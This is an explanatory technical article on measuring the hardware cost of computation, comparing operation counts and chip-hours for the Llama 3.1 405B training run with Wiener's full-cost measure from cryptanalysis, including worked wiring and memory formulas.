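# Measuring the hardware cost of large AI training runs and model-extraction attacks

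## What a large computation uses, and two ways to count it

People usually measure a large computation by the amount of arithmetic it does, stated as a number of operations or as the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. A broader measure counts all the hardware the computation occupies, including memory and wiring, and multiplies it by how long the computation occupies it. Cryptanalysts, who study how to break codes, developed this measure to compare attacks on encryption. Both measures apply equally well to training an AI model or trying to copy one by asking it questions, but one computation can be larger than another by the first measure and smaller by the second.

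The discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty many cryptographic schemes rely on, is a simple case of such a disagreement. In a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying them, the attacker knows an element $g$ and some power of it, $g^x$, and wants to find the exponent $x$. If the group has $n$ elements, Shanks' method takes roughly $\sqrt{n}$ multiplications. The attacker stores a table of about $\sqrt{n}$ widely spaced powers of $g$, then repeatedly multiplies $g^x$ by $g$ until a product appears in the table. Pollard's rho method also takes roughly $\sqrt{n}$ multiplications, but the attacker computes a single chain of elements, each from the one before, until an element repeats. The attacker can detect the repeat while storing only a few elements, and can then compute $x$ from it.

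For an illustrative group of $10^{24}$ elements, either method needs about a trillion multiplications. Shanks' method also has to keep a table of a trillion entries in memory until the search ends. At 15 bytes an entry, the table takes up 15 terabytes, which a count of multiplications doesn't include.

Wiener (2003), in *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks*, used these two methods to argue against counting only what processors do. He argued that processors, memory chips and communications devices differ little when examined closely enough, because all of them contain memory elements, logic gates and wires, and all of these components do something at every tick of the clock. Most of Shanks' table lies idle at any given moment, but Wiener counted idle memory in full unless some other job could use it in the meantime, which he thought unlikely. On his measure, the cost of Shanks' method grows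 as $n^{2/3}$ and that of the rho method as $n^{1/2}$, so the two methods are no longer tied.

### Parameters, tokens, training steps and queries

An AI training run uses far more kinds of hardware than a table and a processor. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes both the model and the machines used to train it.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In a sample of English text, its tokens averaged 3.94 characters.

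Training adjusts the parameters in a long series of steps. In each step, the machines take a batch of text and compute the model's prediction at every position. They compare these predictions with the actual next tokens to measure the error, then work backwards through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. The result is the gradient, which has one number per parameter. The machines then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The next step uses the shifted parameters, so it cannot start until this one has finished.

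A training run is the whole series of steps. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled the batch size early in the run, and doubled it again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. The run used 15.6 trillion tokens in all, which works out to about 1.1 million steps. This stage is called pre-training. Then, in six rounds of post-training, Meta tuned the model to follow instructions, using far smaller sets of examples that human annotators or earlier versions of the model had produced.

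Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and people can query the model. They send text through an interface to a server that runs the model, and the server returns the text the model generates, one token after another. Some interfaces also return the probabilities behind the tokens. A closed model's parameters never leave the server, so anyone who wants to copy the model has to work from its answers. Answering queries takes much less equipment than training. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model whose parameters it published for download, on as many as 16,384 H100 chips. According to NVIDIA, which designs the chips, the model fits on a single server with eight H200s, the successor to the H100.

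### What an AI cluster consists of

A cluster is a set of computers joined by a network fast enough for them all to work on one job. The basic unit of Meta's cluster was the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that now does most AI arithmetic.

The arithmetic units on the chip multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation a language model requires. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication, and NVIDIA gives the H100 a theoretical peak of 989 trillion of them per second (FLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. The processor shares its package with 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that can send the arithmetic units 3.35 terabytes of data a second. This memory holds the chip's share of the parameters and gradients, along with the intermediate results that the backward pass will need.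 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists HBM, the packaging that joins it to the processor, and the supply of advanced silicon wafers for the processors as the three main bottlenecks in making AI chips.

No single chip could hold this model. At two bytes per parameter the parameters alone take 810 gigabytes, ten times the memory of one H100, so the chips have to share the work and exchange results constantly. The links and switches that carry the exchange are the interconnect. Meta's had several layers:

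- Inside a server, NVIDIA's NVLink connects eight chips. Each chip can move 900 gigabytes a second over it, counting both directions.
- Between servers, the links run at 400 gigabits a second, which is 50 gigabytes. Two servers share a rack and one switch.
- A further layer of switches joins 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 chips, with enough capacity for one half of the pod to send to the other half at full speed.
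- A top layer joins eight pods into a cluster of about 24,000 chips. Here Meta economised, and gave the layer only a seventh of the capacity that full-speed traffic between pods would need.

Meta arranged the computation to fit these layers. In the main configuration, it split each layer of the model across the eight chips of a server, which must constantly exchange partial results, and divided the model's 126 layers among 16 servers. One complete copy of the model therefore occupied 128 chips, and 128 copies used all 16,384. In every step, each copy processed its own 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, then all the copies had to combine their gradients over the slower network before any could start the next step. At the rate Meta reports, about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, each step takes a little over six seconds.

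The run also needs a lot of equipment that does no model arithmetic. Each server has two ordinary processors to run it. A separate storage system of 7,500 servers held 240 petabytes, and every chip periodically saved its state there, up to 4 gigabytes per chip, so that the run could resume after a failure. Each H100 can draw 700 watts, so 16,384 of them can draw about 11.5 megawatts, not counting anything else in the building, and the cooling system has to remove nearly all of that as heat. Higher midday temperatures slowed the chips, and throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day. Because the chips worked in synchronised steps, tens of thousands of them could pause or resume together, which strained the electricity supply: the data centre's demand could swing by tens of megawatts.

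Meta's failure records show how far this hardware behaves as one machine. Over 54 days of pre-training the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly. Faulty HBM caused 72 of those stops and a faulty switch or cable caused 35. Because every step needs every chip, one broken part could force the entire job to restart, and one slow chip could hold up thousands of others. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. The dependence between parts matters when deciding what to count, because the arithmetic units were no use for this job without the memory, cables and switches, which the run occupied for just as long.

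### The Llama run in figures

The chip time comes from the model card, the fact sheet released with the model. Microsoft Azure's catalogue page for a smaller model in the same family, *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, reproduces it. The total for on-chip memory comes from a simple multiplication. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the other figures.

| Quantity | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion |
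| Pre-training text | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Pre-training operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip time | 30.84 million H100-hours |
| Chips in use | up to 16,384 |
| Memory on those chips | about 1.3 petabytes |
| Useful arithmetic per chip | 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s |

If all 16,384 chips had run throughout, 30.84 million chip-hours would have taken 78 days. The actual run must have lasted somewhat longer, because Meta ran one stage on 8,192 chips.

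Llama 3.1 is a better example than the closed models of 2026, because their developers publish no comparable detail about their machines. It is an older model, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. It ranked third among the 67 models that Epoch AI was tracking then, and 162nd of 240 by June 2026. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) also uses Llama 3.1, and gives its openness to reproducible experiments as a reason.

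Using an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, as the example introduces one distortion. The model is dense, so every parameter takes part in processing every token. To keep training stable, Meta chose this design over a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has to hold more parameters in memory for the same amount of arithmetic, so an example based on Llama probably understates the importance of memory for such models.

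### Who uses which measure

Forecasters mostly count operations, and Meta's planning for a large training run shows why. Its researchers first trained small models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and noted which size did best at each budget. Extending the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave a model of 402 billion parameters, very close to the size they went on to build. They also used operation counts to predict the finished model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, and the prediction was only slightly too low. Such forecasts don't depend on the make of the chips or the layout of the network, which is useful because the hardware changes every couple of years.

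Regulators use the same unit. Several laws impose extra duties on a developer whose total training operations exceed a threshold. A developer can calculate its total from the size of the model and the amount of text before choosing a cluster.

Cryptanalysts use both families of measure, depending on what they want to know. To judge whether a cipher is safe, they often count operations. *cryptattacktester 20240612* (2024), which presents software for checking claims about the cost of attacks, reports for example that a brute-force search for a key of AES-128, a standard cipher, takes a median of fewer than $2^{141.89}$ operations on single bits. Wiener himself defended counting only processor steps when choosing key lengths, because someone may later find a way to remove an attack's need for memory, as Pollard did for Shanks' method, and a key length chosen this way already allows for that.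 But he objected to inferring that two attacks with equal step counts cost the same to carry out. To compare attacks, he used what he called full cost, the number of components multiplied by how long they are used.

The people who build clusters think in a similar way, if only because they have to pay for everything. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of producing AI chips expressly excludes switches, network cards, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building and land, but a cluster's owner has to pay for these too. Whatever capacity one training run occupies is also unavailable for other work until the run ends. Builders add these things up in money, while Wiener counted components, and a price also reflects scarcity and the seller's margin. For the Llama run, Meta published the operation count and much of the parts list but no figure that combines them, so any full cost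 has to be calculated from the two.

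## Counting operations and processor-hours

Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for training Llama 3.1 405B follows almost exactly from the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which its researchers chose before training. An outsider who knows neither number can still estimate the total from the number of chips and the hours they ran. For this model, that estimate is about 17 per cent higher.

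### Six operations per parameter per token

Nearly all of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. To process a token, the chips turn it into a list of numbers and pass that list through one matrix after another. If $x$ is the list that enters a matrix $W$, the list $y$ that comes out is

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Each parameter $W_{ij}$ appears once in these sums. The chip multiplies it by $x_j$ and adds the product to the running total for $y_i$, which is two operations. A model with $N$ parameters therefore needs about $2N$ operations per token for the forward pass, in which it makes its predictions.

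In the backward pass, the chips start from the error $E$ in the predictions and work back through the matrices. When they reach a given matrix, they already know how the error changes with each of its outputs, a quantity written $\delta_i$. They need two more results:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i W_{ij}\,\delta_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_{\text{tokens}} \delta_i\,x_j$$

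The chips pass the left-hand result back to the preceding matrix, where it plays the part of $\delta$. The right-hand result is the gradient. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token, so the backward pass needs about $4N$ operations per token. Adding the forward pass gives $6N$, and for a training text of $D$ tokens the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.79 × 10²⁵, which matches Meta's figure.

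The rule ignores some small items. The chips also update the parameters, but only once per step, and a step covers 16 million tokens. Even if the update took 20 operations per parameter, that would be negligible beside the 96 million operations per parameter already performed in the step. The table that converts tokens into lists of numbers also contains parameters, but the chips only look up a row in it, which requires no multiplication. In Llama's case, this table has about 2.1 billion entries, half a per cent of the model's parameters.

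### Where the rule goes wrong

The first serious error in $6ND$ arises with long passages. In a step called attention, a language model compares each token with others in the passage and blends in information from them. These comparisons involve no parameters, so $6ND$ leaves them out. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a fuller formula from the work on Google's PaLM model, $6N + 12LHQT$ operations per token. Here $L$ is the number of layers, $HQ$ is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the passage. In every layer, comparing one token with $T$ others takes $2HQT$ operations, and blending their information takes another $2HQT$. The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to $12HQT$ per layer.

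With Llama's 126 layers and lists of 16,384 numbers, attention adds 8 per cent to the operations that involve parameters when passages are 8,192 tokens long, and 134 per cent when they are 131,072 tokens long. The formula gives a high estimate, because it counts every pair of tokens although each token needs only those before it. In a benchmark for training the same model, NVIDIA uses a figure of 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a passage of 8,192 tokens, 9 per cent more than the simple rule gives. Meta left long passages until late in pre-training because of the extra computation, and used only about 800 billion tokens to extend the length the model could handle. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at only about 2 per cent of the total for a run in which tokens could not attend to other documents in the same passage.

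In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ has to be the number of parameters that each token uses. If a model has a trillion parameters but each token uses only 50 billion, putting the full trillion into the rule would overstate the operations twentyfold. Beam's developers count only the active parameters. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that run language models, does the same, although its software uses the total when the active number is unavailable.

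Recomputation raises the true count. Storing all the intermediate results for the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so a developer may discard them and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds $2N$ operations per token, so the chips perform $8N$ where the rule gives $6N$. A count of operations performed therefore includes work done to save memory. Meta avoided recomputation for passages of 8,192 tokens by freeing memory as soon as it could.

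With reinforcement learning, the amount of training text is no longer enough to estimate the number of operations. The model generates answers, and training then reinforces those that scored well. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about $2N$ operations, and training on it takes the usual $6N$. Each token therefore takes at least $8N$ operations if the developer trains on every answer. A developer who discards most answers uses far more operations per token kept.

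Meta's post-training used a simpler relative of this method, called rejection sampling. For each prompt, the model typically produced 10 to 30 answers, and a second model trained on human preferences judged them. If Meta kept one answer per prompt and all answers were about the same length, generating them took between $20N$ and $60N$ operations per token kept. Judging them took more operations. This hardly affects Llama's total, because post-training used so little text, but $6ND$ is unreliable for runs that devote a large share of their computation to generating answers.

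### Working from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation}$$

The peak rate is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if its arithmetic units were always in use. Utilisation is the share of that rate that goes into useful model computation. The number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, measured in chip-hours, is often easier to find than either figure alone. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) based their cost estimates in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* on chip-hours because developers often keep the length of a run private.

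Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, the rate Meta reports when using 16,384 chips, the total is 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The lowest and highest rates Meta reports give totals of 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.8 × 10²⁵. All three totals are higher than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations calculated from the number of parameters and training tokens.

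Interruptions probably explain much of the gap. They may have taken up to a tenth of the chip-hours, and removing a tenth lowers the estimate to 4.0 × 10²⁵. Attention may account for the rest. If Meta's figure of 400 trillion operations per second includes attention, the estimate should be compared with $6ND$ plus about 8 per cent, or 4.1 × 10²⁵, which closes the gap.

Smaller batches early in the run could also have contributed. Meta published rates only for batches of 16 million tokens, but the run began with smaller ones, which probably kept the chips less busy. Another possible factor is that the hours cover more than pre-training. Meta's model card for the whole family, *Llama 3.1 8B*, defines them as the total chip time required to train each model and doesn't separate the stages.

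The card also lets us compare the three sizes of Llama 3.1. In the table below, operations are calculated as $6ND$, with 15 trillion tokens for the two smaller models, and the average rate is operations divided by chip time. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and the scores shown are from before post-training.

| Model | Operations (6ND) | H100-hours | Average rate per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | MMLU score |
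|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.46 million | 137 trillion FLOP/s | 14% | 66.7 |
| 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 250 trillion FLOP/s | 25% | 79.3 |
| 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 341 trillion FLOP/s | 35% | 85.2 |

The largest model took 53 times as many operations as the smallest but only 21 times as many chip-hours. Attention explains part of the difference because it is a bigger share of a small model's work. By the PaLM formula, it adds 27 per cent for the 8B model at 8,192 tokens. Most of the difference remains unexplained. The operation count was a poor guide to chip-hours even within one family of models trained on one type of chip.

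### Measuring utilisation

Engineers measure utilisation by timing training steps. They multiply the number of tokens in a step by the operations per token, then divide by the step's duration, the number of chips and the peak rate of one chip. They normally count only the operations that the model requires, so recomputation lowers the measured utilisation.

Meta achieved 43 per cent of its chips' peak arithmetic rate on 8,192 chips and 41 per cent on 16,384. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the drop to each copy of the model having half as much text to process per step, since the number of chips doubled while the batch stayed the same size. Utilisation was 38 per cent for passages of 131,072 tokens. The rest of the capacity is lost mostly while the arithmetic units wait for data from memory or from other chips.

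Beam's figures, from NVIDIA's newer B300 chip, are much lower. Utilisation was 21 per cent while pre-training ran steadily and 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. In a later stage with passages of 32,000 tokens, the median was 13.7 per cent. Some of that last drop may come from the counting, since Beam's developers left out attention, which takes more operations as passages get longer. Even at 21 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, the B300 did about 470 trillion, more than Meta got from an H100 at 41 per cent.

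Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a utilisation range of 20 to 70 per cent for AI training, compared with 5 to 20 per cent for common supercomputing jobs. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours could therefore misjudge the number of operations by a factor of three or more. Differing definitions of utilisation add to the uncertainty. For Google's AI chips, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the operations by the time the chips spent performing them, which excludes idle periods and gives a higher result than dividing by the full length of a step.

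### A FLOP is not a fixed unit

Computers can store a number in more or fewer bits. Fewer bits mean less precision, but the arithmetic units for short numbers take up less of the chip and each number takes up less memory. Chip designers have used this to raise peak rates enormously. Epoch AI compared the formats on the H100 and on AI chips in general:

| Format | Bits | H100 peak, trillion operations per second | H100 speed relative to FP32 | Average speed relative to FP32, all chips |
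|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | about 67 | 1 | 1 |
| TF32 | 19 | 495 | 7 | 5 |
| FP16 | 16 | 990 | 15 | 8 |
| INT8 | 8 | 1,980 | 30 | 13 |
| INT4 | 4 | – | – | 18 |

The last two formats hold whole numbers, so operations on them are not floating-point operations, but people often add them to the same totals.

By 2023 this spread had become an argument against using FLOP to forecast or regulate AI. If one chip can do 30 times as many operations in one format as in another, a total that doesn't specify the format is a poor guide to the hardware used. A second objection is that arithmetic accounts for only a small share of the cost of AI hardware. Buyers pay largely for fast memory and fast links, so a measure of arithmetic alone leaves out much of what makes a large run difficult.

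The figure of 30 exaggerates the effect of precision, however, because it compares the H100's ordinary arithmetic units at 32 bits with its specialised matrix units at 8 bits. Within the matrix units, going from TF32 to 8 bits makes the chip four times as fast, and going from 16 bits to 8 makes it twice as fast. A developer training a large language model would use the matrix units anyway, so a factor of two to four is a more realistic measure of the ambiguity. The second part of the argument doesn't depend on the figure.

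In 2023, Epoch AI noted that developers often trained at higher precision than the lowest their chips supported, because lower precision can make a model less accurate. Eight-bit training has since made the ambiguity matter in practice. NVIDIA's instructions for benchmarking the training of Llama 3.1 405B give the H100's peak rate in both 16 and 8 bits, but the number of operations per passage is the same for both because the rule ignores precision. An 8-bit run could therefore have the same operation count as Meta's and need as little as half the chip time. If 4-bit arithmetic doubled the rate again, the run could need as little as a quarter. In practice the saving is smaller, because some steps need more precision. Even in Meta's 16-bit run, the chips added up gradients in 32 bits.

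Utilisation has become ambiguous in the same way. An H100 that delivers 400 trillion operations per second is running at about 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak but 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak. Both *CCL-Bench 1.0* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* measure utilisation against the 16-bit peak, which makes runs easier to compare but means a very efficient 8-bit run could score above 100 per cent.

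Counting single-bit operations, as cryptanalysts do for AES-128, would make the unit exact but still not proportional to chip time. By long multiplication, multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about four times as many bit operations as multiplying two 8-bit numbers, while the H100 takes only twice as long.

### What the count does well

Despite these problems, forecasters and regulators have good reason to use the operation count, because a developer can calculate it in advance. It also doesn't change with the hardware or with chip prices, so it allows comparisons between runs years apart.

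The main advantage of counting operations is that the count predicts how good a model will be, at least among models built in the same way. In the Llama 3.1 family, each six- to ninefold increase in operations came with a clear rise in the MMLU score. Meta used small training runs to plan the large one, and found that the best number of tokens grows roughly as the 0.53 power of the operation budget. Since operations are proportional to parameters times tokens, the best model size must grow at nearly the same rate. Meta also found that the exact balance between model size and tokens matters less as the budget grows, so a planner can predict a good deal from the budget alone.

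To forecast the ARC Challenge score, Meta's researchers first related the number of training operations to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. They then used both the small new models and older Llama 2 models to relate that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. The forecast held up over almost four orders of magnitude. Chip-hours would have been far less useful, as the uneven rates within the Llama 3.1 family suggest.

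The relationship between operations and performance holds only when the training method and data stay much the same. Meta finished training an 8-billion-parameter model with a small amount of text that included practice problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This took few extra operations and improved the model's score on that test by 24 per cent, but it did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model. Developers may also choose a weaker model than their budget allows. Meta trained its smaller models on far more text than would give the best result for the operations used, because small models are cheaper to run.

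### What the count omits

A total for the final run leaves out the work that led up to it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run. They based this range on evidence about three earlier language models (GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM) and on Meta's general use of its AI hardware. For Llama 3.1 405B, the range gives a total of 4.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

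The operation count also leaves out how much memory the run needs, how much data moves between chips, and how long the chips sit idle. Two runs of 10²⁵ operations can differ greatly in all of these. One might train a dense model on chips that are busy 40 per cent of the time, while the other trains a mixture-of-experts model with many times the parameters on a larger number of chips that are busy much less of the time.

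Chip-hours capture some of the hardware use that an operation count misses. They include the time an H100 spends waiting for data as well as the time it spends multiplying, and each hour also ties up the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. But an hour on an H100 is not equivalent to an hour on a B300, so chip-hours, unlike operation counts, depend on the hardware. They also leave out everything outside the chip's package, such as Meta's switches, cables, host processors and storage servers.

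## The full-cost measure: every component multiplied by time

Multiplying the price of the whole machine by the time it runs is a simple way to include the equipment that chip-hours leave out. Amirazizi and Hellman (1988) did this for code-breaking machines in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs* to find out whether a large memory makes an attack cheaper.

In many search problems with $N$ possible answers, an attacker can use memory to save operations. $T$ operations and $M$ words of memory are enough if $TM$ is about $N$. Amirazizi and Hellman gave the example of a discrete logarithm problem with $2^{50}$ possible answers. A computer that tries one answer every microsecond needs almost 36 years to try them all. With about a million words of memory, it needs only $2^{30}$ operations, which take 18 minutes.

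They argued that this saving stops growing as problems get larger. A machine with $P$ processors and $M$ words of memory costs $c_pP + c_mM$, where $c_p$ and $c_m$ are the prices of one processor and one word. If a machine has one processor and its memory keeps growing, memory eventually makes up nearly the whole price. The cost of a run is then proportional to $M$ times $T$, which is $N$, the same as for a small machine that tries every answer. On a minicomputer of the time, a processor cost about 2,000 dollars and a word of memory about 0.002 dollars, so adding memory could make an attack at most a million times cheaper.

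To do better, they added processors, which shorten the run and hardly raise the price once memory is the main expense. In their most extreme design, $N$ processors share $N$ words of memory through a network of switches and solve $N$ problems at once. Each solution then costs about as much as a single step, even including the work of filling the memory. They counted the switches in this network but left the wires for further study, although they expected wiring to become the main cost in very large machines.

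Wiener defined full cost as the number of components multiplied by time. A memory cell, a logic gate and a fixed length of wire each count as one component, up to a constant factor. Since a method's full cost depends on the machine that runs it, Wiener used the machine that minimizes it. Finding that machine mostly means choosing how many processors to use.

The most debatable part of the definition is that it counts idle memory in full, on the grounds that no other job can use that memory in the meantime. In *Memory adds no cost to lattice sieving*, Jaques reaches the same view through opportunity cost, because the builder could have bought processors instead of memory or wire and used them in every step. The argument is weaker if several jobs can read the same table. An attacker with many keys to break can share one table among them, which greatly reduces the cost per key.

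### How much wire a shared memory needs

Suppose $n$ processors share a memory of $n$ blocks, and at every clock tick each processor requests data from a block chosen at random. Wiener connected the processors to the blocks with columns of switches. Each switch receives two streams of requests and sorts them by one binary digit of the address. The first column separates requests for the upper half of the memory from those for the lower half, the next column divides each half in two, and so on until every request reaches its block. This takes about $n \log n$ switches, which is not many more than the number of processors.

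The wires are a bigger problem. Wiener first placed the processors, switches and memory blocks in straight columns and counted only the vertical distance wires travel between columns. Eight processors need 12 units of wire, and sixteen need 56. The total roughly quadruples each time the number of processors, $n$, doubles, so it grows as $n^2$.

A better layout places the $n$ memory blocks in a square with sides $\sqrt{n}$ long, so the longest wires need to be only about $\sqrt{n}$ long. There are about $n$ of these wires, which makes $n^{3/2}$ units of wire in total. They fill a volume of about $n^{3/2}$, so the machine has to be about as deep as it is wide. A machine with a million processors contains about a billion units of wire, or a thousand for each processor.

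Wiener showed that no other network can do better. Suppose the wires have a total volume $W$ and everything is packed into a cube. The cube's sides must then be at least about $W^{1/3}$ long. Now cut the cube into three equal slabs, with the processors and memory spread evenly among them. About a third of the requests from the first slab are for memory in the third, so on the order of $n$ requests have to cross the middle slab at every tick. Each wire can carry only a limited number of requests at a time, so about $n$ wires must each run a distance of about $W^{1/3}$. This gives

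$$W \gtrsim n\,W^{1/3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W \gtrsim n^{3/2}$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant factor".

Wires can cost more than the computers they connect. To explain why, Wiener imagined every computer on the internet making millions of requests a second to the memories of other computers chosen at random. Browsers at the time typically received millions of bytes a day, mostly from a few servers. Either the network would have to be many orders of magnitude more expensive to handle the heavier traffic, or the computation would have to run many orders of magnitude more slowly.

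### From wiring to a general formula

Most attacks don't have equal numbers of processors and memory blocks, and many access the shared memory less often. Wiener therefore described a machine by its number of processors $p$, its units of memory $m$, and its memory access rate $r$, the amount of data each processor exchanges with the shared memory per unit of time. An $r$ of 1 means that every processor uses the memory constantly, while an $r$ of 1/1,000 means that each processor uses it about once every thousand steps.

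When $r$ is small, a group of $1/r$ processors can share one line to the memory, so the whole machine needs only $pr$ lines. Putting $pr$ in place of $n$ in the earlier result gives $(pr)^{3/2}$ for the wiring. Wiener's Theorem 1 says that the machine needs a number of components on the order of

$$p + m + (pr)^{3/2}$$

The theorem also establishes that no machine can work with fewer. Some flat surface through the machine has at least half the processors on one side and at least half the memory on the other, and on the order of $pr$ wires have to cross it. Because the wires have thickness, they must spread out over an area of about $pr$, so some of them cross at points about $\sqrt{pr}$ apart. The requests are random, so many go from processors near one edge of this area to memory near the opposite edge. That takes about $pr$ wires, each at least about $\sqrt{pr}$ long, for a total length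 of at least about $(pr)^{3/2}$.

If the computation takes $T$ steps in all and the processors share the work equally, it lasts for $T/p$ units of time. Multiplying the number of components by this time gives the full cost, up to a constant factor:

$$F = \frac{T}{p}\left(p + m + (pr)^{3/2}\right) = T + \frac{Tm}{p} + T\,p^{1/2}\,r^{3/2}$$

The term $T$ is the cost of the processors. It doesn't depend on the number of processors, because twice as many finish in half the time. The term $Tm/p$ is the cost of the memory. It falls as processors are added, because the computation occupies the memory for less time. The term $T\,p^{1/2}\,r^{3/2}$ is the cost of the wiring. It rises as processors are added, because doubling them nearly triples the wire but only halves the time.

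Full cost is therefore at least the number of steps, $T$, apart from constant factors. To bring it down to $T$, the builder needs about as many processors as units of memory, which keeps $Tm/p$ from exceeding $T$. The wiring term also has to stay below $T$, which requires $r$ to be no more than about $p^{-1/3}$. For example, a million processors could each use the shared memory about once every hundred steps. Each processor can also have a small private memory, with no limit on how often it uses it.

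If the processors use the shared memory at nearly every step, the full cost can't get that low. Adding processors reduces the memory term but increases the wiring term, so the cheapest design is roughly where the two are equal:

$$\frac{Tm}{p} = T\,p^{1/2}\,r^{3/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{m^{2/3}}{r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx T\,r\,m^{1/3}$$

The cube root can be understood physically. A cube that holds $m$ units of memory has sides of length $m^{1/3}$, and the cost of each access is proportional to that length.

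### An example with a trillion steps and a trillion units of memory

The full cost of an algorithm that takes $n$ steps and needs $n$ units of memory depends on how many processors can share the work and how often they use the memory. The table gives the full cost under Wiener's formula for $n = 10^{12}$, with all constant factors set to one and results rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Processors | Access rate | Duration | Memory | Wiring | Full cost |
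|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10¹² | 10¹² | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10⁸ | 1 | 10⁴ | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹² | 1 | 1 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹² | 1/10,000 | 1 | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹² |

The top row describes what Wiener called "one lonely PC" attached to a large memory. Its full cost is $n^2$ because a trillion memory cells are tied up while one processor takes a trillion steps. With $n^{1/2}$ processors, or a million, the memory is in use for only a millionth as long, and the full cost falls to $n^{3/2}$. If the processors have to read the memory at every step, the full cost is lowest with $n^{2/3}$ processors, at $n^{4/3}$. With a trillion processors, the cost rises again because the machine is almost entirely wire.

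The full cost falls to $n$ only if the work divides among a trillion processors and just one step in 10,000 uses the shared memory. All five machines perform the same trillion steps, yet their full costs differ by a factor of up to a trillion. Wiener suggested that a full cost above the number of steps could be seen as a failure to parallelise the method properly, but added that for many attacks nobody knows whether better parallelisation is possible.

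### Shanks' method against Pollard's rho

To solve a discrete logarithm problem in a group of $2^{120}$ elements, Shanks' method needs about $2^{60}$ multiplications and a table of $2^{60}$ entries, with a table lookup after each multiplication. Each entry holds a 120-bit group element and an exponent of about 60 bits, so the table takes up about 26 exabytes, roughly 20,000 times the memory on the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

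On a single processor, the full cost of Shanks' method is $2^{60}$ steps times $2^{60}$ units of memory, or $2^{120}$. An attacker could try every exponent on a small machine for the same full cost. The cheapest design uses $m^{2/3} = 2^{40}$ processors, about a trillion, and finishes in $2^{20}$ steps. Its full cost is

$$F \approx T\,r\,m^{1/3} = 2^{60} \times 1 \times 2^{20} = 2^{80}$$

Pollard's rho method also takes about $2^{60}$ multiplications but stores only a few elements, so its full cost is about $2^{60}$, a million times lower.

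A single processor would take far too long to do $2^{60}$ multiplications, and dividing one long chain of calculations among several processors doesn't work well. Attackers instead use a variant called parallel collision search, which Wiener had developed with Paul van Oorschot. Each processor starts a chain from a different element and reports to the shared memory only when it reaches a distinguished element, one with an easily recognised property such as a certain number of leading zeros. Once two chains reach the same element, they continue identically, so both processors report the same distinguished element. The attacker can then work out the logarithm from the two starting points.

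With $2^{40}$ processors, parallel collision search also finishes in about $2^{20}$ steps. Each processor needs to report only a few elements in that time, so the machine needs little memory and negligible wiring. The machine for Shanks' method has the same number of processors and takes the same time, but contains about $2^{60}$ components instead of $2^{40}$.

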